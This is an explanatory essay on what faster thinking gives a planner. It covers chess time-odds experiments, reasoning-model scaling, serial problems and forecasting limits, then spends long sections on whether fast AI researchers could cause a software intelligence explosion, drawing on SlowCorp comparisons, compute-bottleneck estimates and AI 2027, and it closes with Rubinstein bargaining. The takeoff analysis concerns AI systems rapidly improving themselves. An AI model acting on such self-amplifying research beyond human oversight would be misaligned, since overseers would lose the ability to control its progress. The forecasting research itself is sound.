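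Models may also misjudge time when they plan, because they learn how long work takes largely from people's accounts of their own work. A model that relies on these accounts may allow two weeks for a job it could finish in an afternoon, or promise a quick answer and then reason past the deadline.

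## What extra thinking time adds to a plan

A planner's plans don't improve in proportion to its thinking speed. Measuring how much they improve requires giving the same mind the same task with different amounts of time and scoring the results. Chess is the best-studied case, because programs can play thousands of games against copies of themselves and human masters play under several official time limits.

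### What a doubling is worth in chess

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 points gives 91 per cent.

Chessprogramming Wiki's *Match Statistics* reports a 2016 experiment by Andreas Strangmüller with the chess program Komodo 9.3. Two copies played a match of 3,000 games, with one copy given twice as much time as the other. He then doubled the time for both copies and ran another match, repeating this until he had run eight. The table shows five of these matches, with the time each copy had for the whole game. Both copies also got a little extra time for each move.

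| Time allowed | Gain in Elo | Longer-thinking copy won | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds against 10 | 144 | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| 80 seconds against 40 | 112 | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| 5 minutes against 3 (rounded) | 93 | 30% | 65% | 4% |
| 21 minutes against 11 (rounded) | 59 | 22% | 73% | 5% |
| 43 minutes against 21 (rounded) | 51 | 19% | 77% | 4% |

Each doubling of thinking time helped, but by less than the one before. A ratio of 50 is 5.6 doublings. If we add up Strangmüller's steps, a copy that starts with ten seconds gains about 630 points from fifty times as much thinking, but the gain is only about 450 over the longest games he tested. Raising s from 50 to 1,000 would give another 4.3 doublings, each presumably adding less than the one before.

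The slower copy almost never won at any speed, but with more time it turned many losses into draws, and in the longest games it avoided defeat four times out of five. A slower party that only needs to hold its position may therefore be much safer than the difference in speed suggests, if it has enough time to find a sound defence.

Other tests show the same general pattern. According to *Useful data*, a collection of measurements on the chess program Stockfish, giving one copy eight times as long as another gave it an advantage of 218 points, or 73 per doubling. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which draws on more than 110,000 games, also found that the gain per doubling almost flattens out, although it included only a few hundred games for the longest searches. Accurate comparisons between top programs usually take tens of thousands of games, according to Stockfish's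 *FAQ*, so the downward trend is more reliable than any single figure.

Better software can make up for having much less time to think. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in ten-second games. In one-minute games it was still 46 points behind with eight times as long, and the developers estimate that it would need 16 times as long to draw level. Extra speed was therefore a poorer substitute for better software in the longer games.

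### Human players in fast and slow games

Human masters also play worse when they have to hurry. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan rates players by comparing their moves with those of strong programs. According to his preliminary figures in *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), elite players performed 200 to 210 rating points worse on average when each player had 25 minutes, about a quarter of the usual time, and 280 to 290 points worse with 15 minutes. A quarter of the time is two halvings, so each halving lowered their performance by roughly 100 points.

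The loss is smaller near the normal pace. Regan thought it about right that cutting thinking time by 25 to 30 per cent would lower a player's rating by about 30 points, which works out at 60 to 70 points per halving. If every doubling beyond the normal pace added as much, a world champion at s = 50 would gain 340 to 400 points and score about 90 per cent against the same champion at ordinary speed. Nobody has tested this, and the shrinking gains in Komodo's games suggest the real figure would be lower.

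Psychologists disagree about how much of a chess master's skill comes from calculating ahead. In a study published in 2003, Chabris and Hearst used a program to count blunders, mostly moves at least one and a half pawns worse than the best one available. Grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in fast ones, where they had less than a sixth of the time. Chabris and Hearst considered this a substantial increase. Gobet argues in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that if calculation were the key, so large a cut in time should have raised the blunder rate by more than 36.5 per cent. He believes that masters rely mainly on recognising patterns, which takes little time.

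Gobet also points out that top players lose more games through accumulated small errors than through blunders. The count of blunders excludes those small errors, so it is compatible with Regan's larger estimate of how much hurrying weakens play.

Knowledge can matter far more than time. Gobet cites the psychologist De Groot's remark that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* found that results in blitz, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ratings. This means that largely the same people win at both speeds. It doesn't mean that blitz is played nearly as well as slow chess, because both players in a blitz game are hurrying.

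*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves by professionals. In slow games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best one. The association remained among positions of similar complexity. The paper's likely explanation is that players think longest about the positions they personally find hard. Players made better moves when they had more time left on the clock, as one would expect if time helps. But they chose how long to think, so neither result measures the effect of an extra minute.

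In 12.5 million online chess games, players also spent longer on positions where further analysis had more to offer, according to *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. This is one reason to expect diminishing returns from extra thinking time well beyond chess. A planner who is short of time already spends it on the decisions where it matters most, so a faster planner spends the additional hours on decisions where it matters less.

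### Language models that reason for longer

Reasoning models show a similar pattern on some tests. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, improved more when its effort setting was raised from low to medium than from medium to maximum, although the second increase added far more time.

Problems that need more reasoning from people also seem to need more from models. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues gave people and models the same problems, of seven types. The problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both. The researchers counted tokens because a model's time in seconds depends heavily on its hardware.

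More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned, so the researchers designed five main tasks to look for conditions under which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and they found some. The effect was small on tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, which suggests that long reasoning has its own failure modes. A longer chain of reasoning presumably gives a model more chances to take up an irrelevant detail or abandon a correct first answer. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their results don't show how common these are in ordinary work.

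Training can change whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer, and the accuracy of a model with standard training fluctuated without clear benefit. When the researchers rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, accuracy climbed to a peak of 76.5 per cent. When they also penalised overthinking, it reached 77.1 per cent with 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, or about 30 words. On a task like that, a faster model answers sooner, but spending the saved time on more reasoning would not improve its answer.

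Extra time cannot hurt a planner that stops thinking at the right point. The models that got worse with more time were presumably bad at this, and running them ten times faster would produce the wrong answer sooner.

### Problems that have to be solved in order

Many copies can replace one fast mind only if the work can be divided among them. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many important problems in reasoning, decision-making and the prediction of physical systems do not divide well, so progress on them requires more steps in sequence and adding parallel computation is not enough.

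For example, extra people can't speed up a hard Sudoku puzzle the way they could a stack of easy ones, because each square depends on others.

The formal version depends on how the number of necessary steps grows with the size of a problem, N. A problem counts as parallel if a circuit can solve it with a number of components that grows no faster than a fixed power of N, and if the longest chain of components grows no faster than a fixed power of log N. For a million inputs, log N (base 2) is about 20, so a chain that grows with the square of log N has about 400 steps instead of a million. Liu and colleagues call every other problem *inherently serial*.

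One of their examples is Rule 110, which generates rows of black and white cells. A cell's colour in the next row depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so the whole rule is a table with eight entries. The obvious way to find a cell's colour a thousand rows down is to work out every row in between. A larger table lets you skip rows, but a cell's colour ten rows down depends on 21 cells at the top, so the table needs 2<sup>21</sup> entries, about two million. A table for jumping fifty rows needs about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. In principle, parallel work can replace sequential steps here, but the table soon becomes too large to be practical.

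Colliding billiard balls are in general just as difficult to predict, because they can be arranged to imitate any computer. Working out where they end up may require following the collisions one by one.

The argument assumes that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps have no fast parallel solution. Most computer scientists accept this, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues also limit the claim to the hardest cases of each problem, so most cases that come up in practice might still have a parallel shortcut. An approximate answer may also be good enough. A logistics planner, for instance, rarely needs the best possible route and could have a thousand copies each improve a different candidate.

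Existing language models fit the argument fairly well. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of sequential steps for each token. Writing out its reasoning lets it use each result in the next step. Aggarwal and Welleck, cited by Liu and colleagues, compared one long chain of reasoning with several shorter ones that voted on the answer. Across four sets of mathematics problems, the long chain consistently did better with the same total number of tokens. On difficult science questions, Muennighoff and colleagues found that voting stopped helping while longer chains continued to improve the results. However, copies that vote never see one another's work, and copies that divided up the problem and exchanged results might do better.

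Liu and colleagues also prove that a class of diffusion models, which refine a rough draft over many rounds, cannot solve inherently serial problems even with unlimited rounds. The theorem covers answers of a fixed size, so it leaves open what a system that writes long texts this way could do. But it is a reason to check whether a model that produces text very fast has lost some ability to reason in sequence.

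Chess analysis can be divided among processors quite well. In the Stockfish measurements, eight processors working together gained 179 points without extra time, while one processor given eight times as long gained 218. Adding processors could therefore provide most of the benefit of a faster chess player. But a long proof in which each lemma depends on the previous one would leave most of the extra processors idle.

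### How far ahead a planner can see

Long thought helps in chess because both players see the whole board and know exactly what each move does. Most plans also rely on a forecast, and in chaotic systems small errors grow exponentially. Amodei listed such systems among the limits on intelligence.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. A forecaster who places a storm within one kilometre today will be about 1,000 kilometres out after 20 days, since ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. To do better, the forecaster improves the starting measurement a thousandfold, to one metre. The gain is

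extra forecast time = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(gain in precision)

= 2 days × log<sub>2</sub>(1,000) ≈ 20 days

Another thousandfold improvement, to one millimetre, adds another 20 days. Even if precision rose in direct proportion to thinking time, a ratio of 50 would extend the forecast by just over 11 days. The actual gain would be smaller, because extra thinking can make better use of existing measurements but cannot supply new ones.

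Whether 20 days matters depends on the plan. That much time could determine when to launch a seaborne invasion, but it would make almost no difference to a five-year investment. Nobody knows how long errors take to double in politics or business, or whether they grow this regularly.

A fast planner can avoid some of the problem by keeping several routes open and revising its plan whenever a new observation arrives, instead of predicting the storm three weeks ahead. Its speed helps it respond thoroughly to each observation, as long as new observations keep coming and switching routes is easy.

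### Planning while the other side sleeps

During an opponent's eight-hour night, a planner at s = 50 has 400 subjective hours, or nearly 17 days, to prepare for the likely replies. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern suggests also planning for what might follow each reply. Chess programs already plan like this during their opponent's turn, which is called *pondering*. If two programs take equally long over their moves, pondering doubles the thinking time of one that always predicts its opponent's move correctly. In Strangmüller's matches, which were played with pondering off, doubling the thinking time was worth between 51 and 144 points.

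The more replies are possible, the less time a planner can spend on each line of play. The table shows how much subjective time a single planner could give each line if it divided the night equally among them.

| Likely replies at each turn | One turn ahead | Two turns | Three turns | Five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 133 hours | 44 hours | 15 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 20 | 20 hours | 1 hour | 3 minutes | 0.45 seconds |

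Preparations for different replies are mostly independent, so copies help a lot. With one copy for each likely reply, every one of those replies gets the full 17 days of preparation. Three copies can cover three replies one turn ahead, but covering 20 replies at each of three turns takes 8,000 copies (20 × 20 × 20).

Preparation works best when there are few possible replies and the planner already has the information it needs to answer them. Suppose a company expects a regulator to decide by morning whether to approve its application, refuse it or ask for another test. The company has the complete file and the published rules. Overnight, a fast planner could draft an appeal, design the test and check both against every earlier decision. Much of this work would be useful whatever the regulator decided.

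Extra time to think about an opponent's reply is of little use when that reply depends on something hidden. If a rival is about to announce a product that nobody outside has seen, 17 days of analysis may go into countering the wrong product. Reed's board-game strategies fail in much the same way. A planner would probably do better to spend part of the night looking for evidence, though the people who could answer its questions may also be asleep.

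A surprise still does less harm to a fast planner than to a slow one. If the rival's announcement comes at nine and the company has to respond by ten past, a planner at s = 50 has more than eight subjective hours to make a new plan.

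## Whether faster researchers would cause a fast takeoff

Unlike one that prepares for a regulator's decision, an AI system that spends the night on AI research might be faster the next morning, because it could find a way to do the same thinking with less computing power. This possibility is central to the case for a fast takeoff, which depends on the size of the *research speed-up* and whether it keeps growing. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress is with AI researchers than with human researchers alone.

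### How speed feeds back into research

The loop has four steps:

1. A company hands its research to AI systems that match its human researchers in skill but run faster, so it gets through more research each month.
2. Some of this research improves the company's algorithms, so that it needs less computing power for the same result.
3. The company uses the savings to run its AI researchers faster, run more of them, or train better ones.
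4. These find the next improvement sooner.

Most versions of the argument concern only software. As Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain in *Takeoff Forecast*, a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

The obstacle to a fast takeoff is that ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that researchers could make only once. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI systems do all the research, and their research speed is proportional to their efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>(1/r) − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

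| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates without extra chips or people. Economists call this a *software intelligence explosion*. At r = 2, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 41 months, so the process would have to run into some other limit before then.

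A higher speed ratio doesn't change r. If the researchers ran 50 times as fast and nothing delayed them, every figure in the table would shrink by a factor of 50. Progress in the bottom row would still slow down, but its four doublings would take 3.6 months instead of 15 years. A takeoff could therefore be fast by human standards without an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise holds that more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

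### Three companies with the same computing power

Nobody has run a company with researchers at s = 50, so estimates of the initial speed-up rely heavily on thought experiments. In the best-known one, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an Nvidia H100 chip (*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, 2025).

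| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | The median at a leading AI company | The usual mix at a leading AI company | The best in the world |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

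NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents one calendar year at such a company after it automates its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who each get through 50 subjective years. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three, so the AI researchers are only about 17 times as fast per working hour. The factor of 50 also allows for better coordination and for handing simple tasks to weaker models.

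Greenblatt and Lifland ask how long NormalCorp would need to match the algorithmic progress that SlowCorp makes in its week. They guess at most a tenth of NormalCorp's year, or about five weeks, because SlowCorp has far less time, fewer people and no outstanding researchers. NormalCorp would then make at least ten times as much progress as SlowCorp. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies the time by another 50 and improves the staff, so they expect at least a similar gain, with a best guess of 20 times. They do not derive that number, but this step increases the number of staff 50 times, while the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp increases it five times.

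The argument is a test of consistency. Someone who expects little from automation can consistently think that SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp. But if they think SlowCorp would be crippled, they have to explain why a similar change in the other direction would achieve so much less.

Both figures refer to progress in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes roughly half of AI progress since 2020 to algorithms and the rest to more computing power. Ten times the algorithmic progress with no extra computing power therefore means about five times the overall progress. By the same reasoning, Greenblatt and Lifland's figure of 20 would mean about ten.

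### The parallelisation penalty

Greenblatt and Lifland multiply the staff by 50 on the way up but divide it by only five on the way down because extra researchers add less and less. People duplicate one another's work, wait for one another's results and spend time coordinating. Economists describe this *parallelisation penalty* with an exponent:

gain in progress = (increase in staff)<sup>exponent</sup>

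An exponent of 1 would mean no penalty. Greenblatt and Lifland's choice of numbers roughly amounts to an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 staff, and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000:

5<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 3.1 and 50<sup>0.3</sup> ≈ 3.2

So hiring five times as many people at the small company helps about as much as hiring 50 times as many at the larger one. The exponents are estimates based on judgement.

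Serial speed matters so much to the argument because it avoids this penalty. If the exponent stayed at 0.3, a company would need about 460,000 times as many researchers to match the gain from running its existing ones 50 times as fast. Tadepalli also doubts that more researchers can always make up for lower quality. He finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, as many standard models imply.

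If speed counted in full, AutomatedCorp's speed and numbers would give a gain of about 50 × 3.2 = 160, even without better staff. Greenblatt and Lifland's guess of 20 already includes a large discount for the limited supply of chips.

### Why the two steps might differ

Greenblatt and Lifland concede that their comparison could mislead in several other ways. A week is an awkward length of time for human work because people need time to get started and to switch between tasks, so NormalCorp might gain more from its extra 51 weeks than AutomatedCorp gains from its extra 49 years. They suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate.

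SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, whereas AutomatedCorp mostly brings everyone else up to their level. If a few exceptional people account for most of a company's progress, losing them hurts the company more than copying them helps it.

A company may also have balanced its spending between chips and staff. Greenblatt and Lifland compare it to a farm that would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of its usual water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much water on the same land. They doubt that this balance matters much in AI, because the computing power used in research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after the image-recognition system AlexNet, and the field kept advancing.

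Greenblatt and Lifland reply to these objections more broadly by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. The aliens have as much computing power as we do. They could also worry that returns to faster thinking would collapse just above their own speed. Unless we have specific evidence that the collapse comes just above ours, Greenblatt and Lifland think we should expect about as much from the step from humans to faster machine researchers as from the step from the aliens to us.

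The example of the aliens works well against the view that human speed is a natural limit, but less well against the more modest view that returns to speed shrink gradually. When the chess program Komodo played against itself, each doubling of thinking time helped less than the one before, even though the program has no natural speed.

### A week with 500 million chips

Online critics objected to the way the thought experiment spreads computing power over time. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee but could hardly use them. A training run usually doesn't finish ten times sooner on ten times as many chips, because the chips have to keep exchanging data.

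One critic proposed a different SlowCorp, with 200,000 chips for 50 years and staff who come in for one four-hour session a year. Each person would work 200 hours in total, only slightly more than the 168 hours in a week. But they could start a long experiment at the end of each session and read the results at the next. The critic expected this company to achieve much more than the original SlowCorp.

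Greenblatt and Lifland had asked readers to ignore such difficulties. One way is to imagine that SlowCorp's chips and networks are also 50 times faster. The critic replied that this was hard to do, and that most of the intuition had come from the idle chips. This is a serious problem for an argument whose only evidence is intuition, because a reader who pictures SlowCorp struggling with its hardware will overestimate how much slow thinking holds it back.

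Another critic pointed out that today's methods suit today's ratio of staff to chips. If companies had always had SlowCorp's resources, they would have learned to finish a large training run in a day. The original comparison therefore also reflects the disruption caused by a sudden change. AutomatedCorp would face a sudden change too, from NormalCorp's 2,500 chips per researcher to one, but it would have 50 subjective years to adapt.

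### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If faster thinking helps them choose and design experiments so that they need fewer tests, progress can speed up a great deal without more chips. Otherwise, the supply of chips soon limits how fast progress can go.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, the two were presumably easy to substitute for each other. They found that a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58 per cent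 rise in computing power per employee. This elasticity of substitution is well above one, which means that enough research labour could make up for a shortage of chips.

They then considered the possibility that useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. In that case, the relevant measure is how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. The cost of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. When they measured experiments this way, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

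Their model allows an explosion in the first case if returns to research are high enough. In the second, an explosion would require returns so high that human researchers could have produced one by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data, 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption determines how many large experiments a company could run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. The two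 ratios may use different definitions, and a constant error would not affect the result. But the ratio is so uncertain that it could easily have changed over the decade.

Greenblatt and his critics discussed whether a company could speed up its research by working on smaller models. If it made its training runs 1,000 times smaller, it could run many more experiments near that size. By one estimate in the discussion, this would set the company back just over four years of algorithmic progress, which it would recover in under three months if its research went 20 times faster. A critic replied that some discoveries need large models. Researchers probably could not have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, which were too weak to reason.

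The historical record partly supports the critic. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly at large scale. If so, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually stop benefiting from better algorithms. But Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation, which is that companies that expected to keep growing had little reason to look for improvements that worked on small models.

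Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model and considers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking. He finds that an explosion requires two things. AI systems must become able to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to humans will hold back progress. They must also do more research per unit of computing power, or the company will spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. The second requirement is the part of the loop in which better AI runs faster or costs less.

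| Requirement | Estimated return (must exceed 1) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| More kinds of task | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| More research per unit of computing power | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The 49 per cent is not a forecast, because a shortage of chips for experiments could prevent some of these explosions, and growth in the number of chips could cause others.

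### What AI 2027 assumed

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, is the most detailed public account of a takeoff driven by fast AI researchers. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, reaches four milestones in 2027.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Research speed-up (software only) | Time humans alone would need to reach the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coder, but is faster and cheaper | March | 5 | 4 years |
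| AI matches the best human AI researcher, but is faster and cheaper | August | 25 | 19 years |
| AI is vastly better than any human AI researcher | November | 250 | 95 years |
| AI is vastly better than humans at every cognitive task | December | 2,000 | |

Nine months thus contain what would otherwise be 118 years of software research.

At the second milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that OpenBrain spends 5 per cent of its computing power on 200,000 AI researchers, each producing about 400 tokens per second, at least five times as fast as the leading models of late 2026. They treat this workforce as equivalent to 50,000 researchers who finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes a passage in which, by November, 400,000 copies of a later model share one memory.

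A task speed of 30 does not give a research speed-up of 30, because the chips don't get any faster. Each hour of a researcher's thinking now comes with a thirtieth of the computing power. In a small informal poll, AI safety researchers said they would work at about 60 per cent of their normal pace with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent, since research at leading companies needs more chips, and extrapolated to 22 per cent for a thirtieth. Speed alone then gives

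30 × 0.22 = 6.6, or about 7

They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for raising all of them to the level of the best. They then roughly halve the result because copies of one system share the same blind spots, which gives 26, rounded to 25. The factor of 3 implies a parallelisation exponent of about 0.32, close to Greenblatt and Lifland's 0.3, but the two estimates are not independent because Lifland worked on both.

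In another estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed every way such researchers could help and multiplied the gains together, but they rejected the result, 417, as too high. They also used a survey that had asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. The answers for overall AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with an average of about 5. They adjusted this for software-only progress and for better researchers, and got 24. They warn that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement. The closeness of 24 and 26 should carry little weight, because both depend on such adjustments.

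### How the forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, published its new *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. With Lifland's estimates, it put the first milestone about five years later than one of the group's earlier models had. About two of those years came from expecting AI systems to help less with research before the milestone, and about one more came from including the chips needed for experiments. The rest came from updated estimates of other quantities and slower growth in chips and staff.

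Part of the change corrected a mistake. The old model of the years before the milestone left out the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, so in that model, an AI system that doubled researchers' productivity would have doubled the rate of progress indefinitely.

The takeoff is also slower in the new model. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, as in the top row of the table for r. The new model focuses on *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In its median case, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of simulations, the doublings still got faster. The model also gave a 38 per cent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median, partly because it includes growth in computing power.

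The dates then moved earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a slightly less demanding milestone, reached when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*.

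The summer update also lowered the estimated likelihood of very fast takeoffs, because it accounted for the training that many software improvements require before they take effect. If a training run takes three months, a company can train at most four generations in sequence each year, however fast its researchers think. The researchers could still improve the tools around an existing model during each run.

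### What people have measured

Most of the evidence so far is about the productivity of people who use AI, which is easier to measure than the pace of AI progress. Cunningham et al. and the AI Futures Project compile several figures.

| Measurement or estimate | Times the output without AI |
|---|---|
| Coding in a METR study | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Technical workers' own reports to METR | 1.4 to 2 |
| Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research labour | 1.7 |
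| Kokotajlo's estimate for coding at AI companies | 2 |
| Anthropic employees' own reports, April 2026 | 4 |

METR thinks its study understates the gain, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Cunningham and colleagues say the figure from Anthropic's employees is probably too high. In an earlier Anthropic survey, heavy users of its coding tool reported a median gain of 1.25 times. The reported gain therefore rose quickly within seven months, although the two surveys covered different groups and averaged the answers differently. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub that lines of code can grow far more than finished software.

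The pace of progress has risen less. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace, and the gain METR measured there in November was still just under a doubling. This is closer to *AI 2027* than it may appear, because the scenario's fivefold speed-up at the first milestone applies only to software. If computing power kept growing normally, and software and computing power each contributed half of progress, overall progress would be about three times as fast.

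A near-doubling could still be a one-off gain. To find out whether the loop sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Their calculation follows the loop once around:

1. One per cent more research effort makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient, judging by recent years in which both roughly tripled annually.
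2. Algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient raise a model's score by about 0.065 points.
3. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must add at least 1 per cent to research effort.

Each full point therefore has to add about 1 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15 per cent. The paper compares this with the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's employees, assuming that AI gave no help in February 2025. The company's best models gained 16 points between then and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 per cent per point. If the true gain was only twofold, each point added about 4 per cent. Reaching 15 per cent per point would have required about a ninefold gain.

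On these figures, the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough. An important weakness is that it averages over a period in which AI systems became much more useful to researchers. They believe that the gain per point is rising, so the gain for the latest models could be closer to 15 per cent than the average suggests. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which at least shows that the company thought the help was worth paying for.

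Even if the gain passed 15 per cent, it might not stay that high. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that a computer can check quickly, such as making existing programs run more efficiently. This could cause a *growth spurt*, which would end when the easy gains run out or when slower parts of the research delay the rest. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient on that chip.

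## Who gains when a fast party negotiates with a slow one

Thinking faster rarely makes a planner's plans worse, because it can leave the extra time unused. In bargaining, speed can also be a weakness. A mind that experiences one day as 50 might accept poor terms to avoid waiting for a reply. But it can also answer an offer within minutes, while a person may need a day. In a standard economic model of bargaining, how much each side gets depends on both how much the parties dislike waiting and how quickly they reply.

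### Rubinstein's model

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two people who take turns proposing how to divide something valuable. When one side makes an offer, the other either accepts it or refuses and, after a delay, makes the next offer. Neither side has to stand by its earlier offers, the bargaining can go on indefinitely, and each side knows how much the other loses by waiting. Rubinstein looked for strategies without empty threats, meaning that each side would want to carry out its plan at every stage. He proved that, under fairly general conditions, such strategies lead to only one outcome, which the two sides agree on at the first offer. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reviews the model and its many variants.

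Suppose a machine and a human can sign a contract that makes them $1 million better off between them, and they have to divide the million. Let a be the fraction of its value that the human loses by refusing an offer and waiting to make the next one, and let b be the same for the machine. Write m for the machine's share when it makes the offer, and h for the human's share when the human does. The machine has to offer just enough that the human gains nothing by refusing, which is h minus the cost of the wait. The human does the same for the machine:

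m = 1 − (1 − a) × h

h = 1 − (1 − b) × m

Putting the second equation into the first gives

m = a ÷ (a + b − ab)

If the delays are short, a and b are small and ab is negligible. It then hardly matters who goes first, and the machine's share is about a ÷ (a + b).

In Rubinstein's version, both sides take equally long to reply. To let them differ, write r for a party's impatience (the fraction of the deal's value it loses per day of waiting) and D for the number of days it takes to make a counter-offer. The cost of refusing is r × D, so

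machine's share = r<sub>H</sub>D<sub>H</sub> ÷ (r<sub>H</sub>D<sub>H</sub> + r<sub>M</sub>D<sub>M</sub>)

where H stands for the human and M for the machine.

Slow replies hurt the party that makes them, because someone who needs a whole day to produce a counter-offer will accept less. The delay keeps the other side waiting too, but the other side can avoid it by making an acceptable offer. According to Muthoo (1999), in *The Rubinstein Model*, a player's bargaining power depends on the relative size of the two players' costs of haggling, and their absolute size is irrelevant.

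### Three cases at fifty times human speed

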